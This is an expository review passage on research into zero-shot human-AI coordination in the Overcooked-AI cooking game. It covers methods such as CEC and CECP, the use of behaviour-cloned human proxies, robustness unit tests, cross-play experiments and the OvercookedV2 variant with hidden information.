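All the agents above that played with people had trained for the kitchen they were tested in. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent, CEC, trained only through self-play, with newly generated kitchens throughout.

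A small game shows why this might help. Two players score when they stand on different goal squares, one above them and one below. One self-play pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" while another settles on the opposite, and players from different pairs then collide. If the starting and goal squares move every game, a fixed habit stops working. In this game, CEC scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners in a version it had not trained on, where a perfectly responsive player would score about 0.96.

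The generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. Jha and colleagues kept the original five out of training, but training still used their wall plans, because the generator starts from those plans and then moves the pots, dispensers and serving areas.

Eighty people played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. None of the agents had trained on human data. CEC scored higher than FCP, even though FCP had trained in the test kitchen. E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the practice partner and trains a network to predict the partner's actions, scored higher than CEC. But participants rated CEC as a better partner than E3T, and it collided with them least of all the agents. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gives way to people even when this lowers the score.

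In 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners in a method called CECP. They trained self-play agents across generated kitchens and, as in FCP, saved early, middle and late copies. They then trained a new agent across generated kitchens, using six of the self-play agents and their copies as its practice partners.

Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. CECP also trains the agent to predict the next state of the kitchen from its own action and the game so far. To do this well, the agent has to anticipate its partner's move. Without this training task, CECP did clearly worse with unfamiliar agents.

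The agent's internal state also came to reflect its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, CECP tends to use the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to add the last onion. With a beginner, it more often fills the upper pot, so at least one soup starts cooking.

Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with 73 people, again in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Each person played 200 timesteps with each of six agents: CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. CECP had the highest average score in both kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had not trained on human data or in either test kitchen, whereas FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained in the kitchen where people played with them. The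 researchers used CHAI's recordings only to build human proxies for a separate test.

This is the strongest result so far for doing without recordings, but the study included no agent trained on human data. It also left out E3T, which had outscored CEC a year earlier, and GOAT. The earlier studies allow only a rough, indirect comparison with agents trained on human data, through MEP's results in Counter Circuit. MEP beat PPO_BC there in 2024, and CECP has now beaten MEP, so CECP would probably beat PPO_BC there too. But human-steered GAMMA also beat MEP in Counter Circuit, and nobody has yet compared GAMMA and CECP with the same people.

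## What scores in the five kitchens measure

Tests with real people take time to organize, so researchers often try a new agent with a human proxy first. Some later users of CHAI's recordings need them only for this first test. A proxy score is useful if it predicts how the agent would do with people. A more basic doubt about the game is that an agent might score well in the five kitchens because it copes with unfamiliar situations, without being especially good at coordinating.

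### Human proxies as test partners

To build the proxies for their CECP study, Zhang and colleagues split CHAI's recordings 70/30 and trained one behavior-cloned model on each part. They used the model from the smaller part as the test partner. That part has five games per layout, except for Forced Coordination, which has three. Each game has two players, so the Forced Coordination proxy was trained on play from at most six people. None of the agents in the comparison was trained on human data, so the team could have used all 86 games to build the proxies, but keeping the split made the procedure more comparable with earlier work.

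Behavior-cloned proxies, including those from 2019, can't adapt to their partners during a game, so agents with odd habits probably score lower with a proxy than with people. The 2019 proxies also played poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Counter Circuit has since become common in tests with people, so an accurate proxy would be particularly useful there.

A different problem arises when an agent has trained with a human clone, because the clone used for testing is very similar. If the training clone tends to hesitate in front of a pot, the agent can learn to time its moves around this. The test clone may well hesitate in the same place, and the agent then scores points that it wouldn't get with a person. For this reason, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, the GAMMA paper, does not rank PPO_BC and similar agents by their proxy scores and relies on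 games with people instead.

Proxies are still useful during development. The CECP team paid 73 participants $11 each, or about $800 in total, which is affordable for a final test. But each person played only one game with each method, and the team couldn't call them back every time a training setting changed. The GAMMA team used a proxy to track how its agents improved during training, which would be impractical with people. A proxy also doesn't get better with practice, so every agent plays with the same partner.

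Proxy scores have also often agreed with the results of live tests. GAMMA improved on each of the three simulated populations it learned from, both with the proxy and with people. CECP had the highest average score with proxies in the five kitchens and with people in two of them.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with proxies and with people in all five kitchens. Its method, SBC, penalizes practice partners for coming near a chosen state, such as a spot on their usual route, so they have to find another way to cook. The main agent then learns to work with these partners and with copies of itself. In the tests with people, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each kitchen. SBC came first in every kitchen in both kinds of test.

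This agreement is encouraging, but it is mostly about each team's own method ranking first. An agent with a large lead would probably win under most tests, and a team would have less reason to publish if its agent won with proxies but lost with people. It is harder to know whether proxies rank close competitors correctly.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CECP's) offers some evidence on this. The paper's agent, Co-π-tree, is a set of if-then rules that a language model writes. Some rules predict what the partner will do, and others use the prediction to choose the agent's action. In one variant, the action rules ignore the prediction.

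This variant beat the full version in three of the five kitchens with AI partners, but the full version had the higher average in all five with 20 volunteers. The variant's leads were only 2 to 9 points, less than half the value of a soup, so they may be chance, and only one of the six AI partners was a behavior-cloned model. The result is therefore weak evidence against proxies in particular. But with simulated partners alone, the team would have had some reason to drop a feature that seemed to help with people.

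The GAMMA team points out that scores with people can hide some of the difference between agents, because a person can make up for a bad partner by doing the work alone. The team therefore also asked participants to rate each agent, which a proxy can't do.

### The varied-states explanation

Carroll and colleagues raised the more basic doubt about their own results in 2019. BC acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner encounters a wider variety of states, and PPO_BC might have done better simply because of that variety in training. If so, BC's resemblance to a person wouldn't matter, and a suitably random partner made without human data might have helped just as much.

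They thought this unlikely for two reasons. First, population-based training (PBT) should also make an agent more robust than self-play does, yet the PBT agents had the same trouble. Second, planners can work out a plan from any state, so unfamiliar states should not be a problem for them, yet they still did much worse with the human proxy than with copies of themselves.

The argument from population-based training (PBT) is weak because its small population offered little variety. The planners are better evidence because they lost points by predicting their partner wrongly, which practice in more states wouldn't fix. But the planner test covered only two kitchens and used a simulated partner.

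Carroll and colleagues accepted that reinforcement learning across a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance. They wanted to train a single agent on arbitrary layouts, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating, perhaps the same ones people use. Jha and colleagues later tried something similar with CEC. Its good results with people fit the varied-states explanation but don't prove it, since changing the kitchen also stops agents from relying on fixed habits.

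### Unit tests for unusual situations

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues directly tested how agents handle unusual situations. They had first tried this with human partners, but people varied so much that the tests would have needed huge samples.

The researchers instead borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an unusual input and the correct output. For each test, they set up a kitchen situation in which the right behavior is obvious to a person, then checked whether the agent managed it within a time limit. They made several versions of each situation with slightly different starting positions, because a trained agent may pass one and fail another even though the difference should not matter.

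The tests fall into three categories:

- **State robustness:** the right response is the same whoever the partner is. For example, a finished soup is standing on a counter and the agent should deliver it.
- **Agent robustness:** the right response depends on the partner. For example, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, and the agent should get out of the way.
- **Agent robustness with memory:** the agent has to notice over time that its partner is standing still or acting at random, and take over the partner's work.

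None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the agent tests and 75% on the memory tests. Its memory score is surprising because the planner has almost no memory. This suggests that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without working out what kind of partner it has.

The researchers also tried three ways of making agents more robust: better human models, more varied human models, and more varied states, for example by starting training games from situations in recorded human play. Varying the states improved the test results but lowered the average score in validation games. Comparing only average scores would therefore miss the agents' improvement in handling rare situations.

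### The cross-play experiment

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) begins with CHAI's web demo. In Cramped Room, the trained agents often stopped making soup when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, while others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. Even agents trained with human data had such problems, although the agents could still perform every step needed to make soup.

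A small game shows how failures caused by unfamiliar states can look like failures to coordinate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees only the bulb and has to name the animal. He can always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on a code. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, the Bobs often failed with other pairs' Alices, because they had learned only about the bulbs their own partner lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right every time.

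The team looked for the same problem in Overcooked-AI using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The difference between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores shows how much its score drops with an unfamiliar partner. The team trained ten ordinary self-play agents in each kitchen, then ten more with varied starting states.

For the second group, the researchers had every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with copies of itself, starting its games from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated both steps ten times during training. The agents never trained with one another, so they could not develop shared conventions by practicing together. Both groups trained for the same total time.

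| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

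Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures come from unfamiliar states and that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The result in Forced Coordination supports this well, because varied starts closed 87% of the gap there. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to begin with.

The results in the other two kitchens are less clear. Varied starts closed 58% of the gap in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, and agents in both kitchens still lost about a quarter of their points with an unfamiliar partner. These percentages understate the improvement because self-play scores also rose. Cross-play scores more than doubled in both kitchens, and in Coordination Ring they reached 198, not far below the 214 that ordinary agents scored with copies of themselves.

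The remaining gaps could come from states that training still missed or from clashing habits. Clashes seem likely in Coordination Ring, where Zhang and colleagues found that the self-play agents for CECP still disagreed after training across generated kitchens. When an onion was in the bottom left corner, some agents preferred to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. These preferences don't necessarily cause failures, since an agent may still give way.

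The experiment may also make the new agents look better than they are. All ten drew their starting states from the same collection, taken from their own games, so each agent practised in kitchens with onions and dishes where the others tended to leave them. This prepares the agents to play with one another, but it may help less with an outsider.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers train the agents. Kang and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per kitchen with the same basic algorithm, PPO, and found a gap of 66 points in Cramped Room, compared with 2 here, and 190 in Forced Coordination, compared with 61. A small gap can also mean that agents play badly with every partner, as the MEP agents from Kang's team did in Forced Coordination, where they scored 38 with copies of themselves and 43 in cross-play.

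A larger limitation is that no people took part. Gessler and colleagues treat cross-play as an easier substitute for testing with people, because agents that cannot cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with people. That is reasonable, but agents that pass cross-play can still fail with people. Their self-play agents had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Cramped Room, but CHAI's agents got stuck there when a person left plates on the counters. Cramped Room is also one of the kitchens where people scored higher with PPO_BC than with self-play agents in 2019.

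I think we can conclude more narrowly that most of the five kitchens are a poor test of whether separately trained agents can settle on compatible conventions.

Games with people in these kitchens may still be informative. Working with a person includes coping with plates in odd places, even if the agent fails only because it has not seen that state before.

### Hidden information and chance in OvercookedV2

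Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, to make coordination matter more. In the original, both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has information about it that the other lacks. Each can work out a good joint plan from the current state, and they fail only if they choose plans that clash.

Hiding part of the kitchen would not be enough to change this, because if every game starts and unfolds the same way, agents can learn a fixed sequence of moves and ignore what they see. The new version therefore adds chance as well as hidden information. Agents see only nearby tiles. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on a sign visible only from close by. Researchers can also randomize the starting positions and deduct points for serving the wrong dish.

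The team designed three types of kitchen around this. In the first, only one cook can see the recipe, but that cook can give up some points to press a button that reveals it. The second type has no button. The cooks find out whether a dish was right only after delivering it, so they have to work out a set of signals as they play. The third type has neither a button nor feedback, and one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

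Ordinary self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners. In the simpler of the two button kitchens, they averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 in cross-play. They had learned private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, which other agents misread. Varied starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17. FCP had the highest cross-play score in that kitchen, 46, but scored only 64 in self-play. In the kitchens where cooks have to work out signals during the game, none of the four methods averaged more than 23 in cross-play.

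Some results are similar in the new game and the old one. In the simpler kitchen of the third type, varied starting states cut the gap by 61%, from 138 points to 54. That is about the same percentage as in Counter Circuit, so unfamiliar states seem to explain much of the difficulty in the simpler kitchen too.

Gessler and colleagues tested only AI agents in the new kitchens. Games between people who had never played together would show what score is realistic for strangers, especially in kitchens where they have to invent signals. The CECP team suggests the new version as a further test for its agent.
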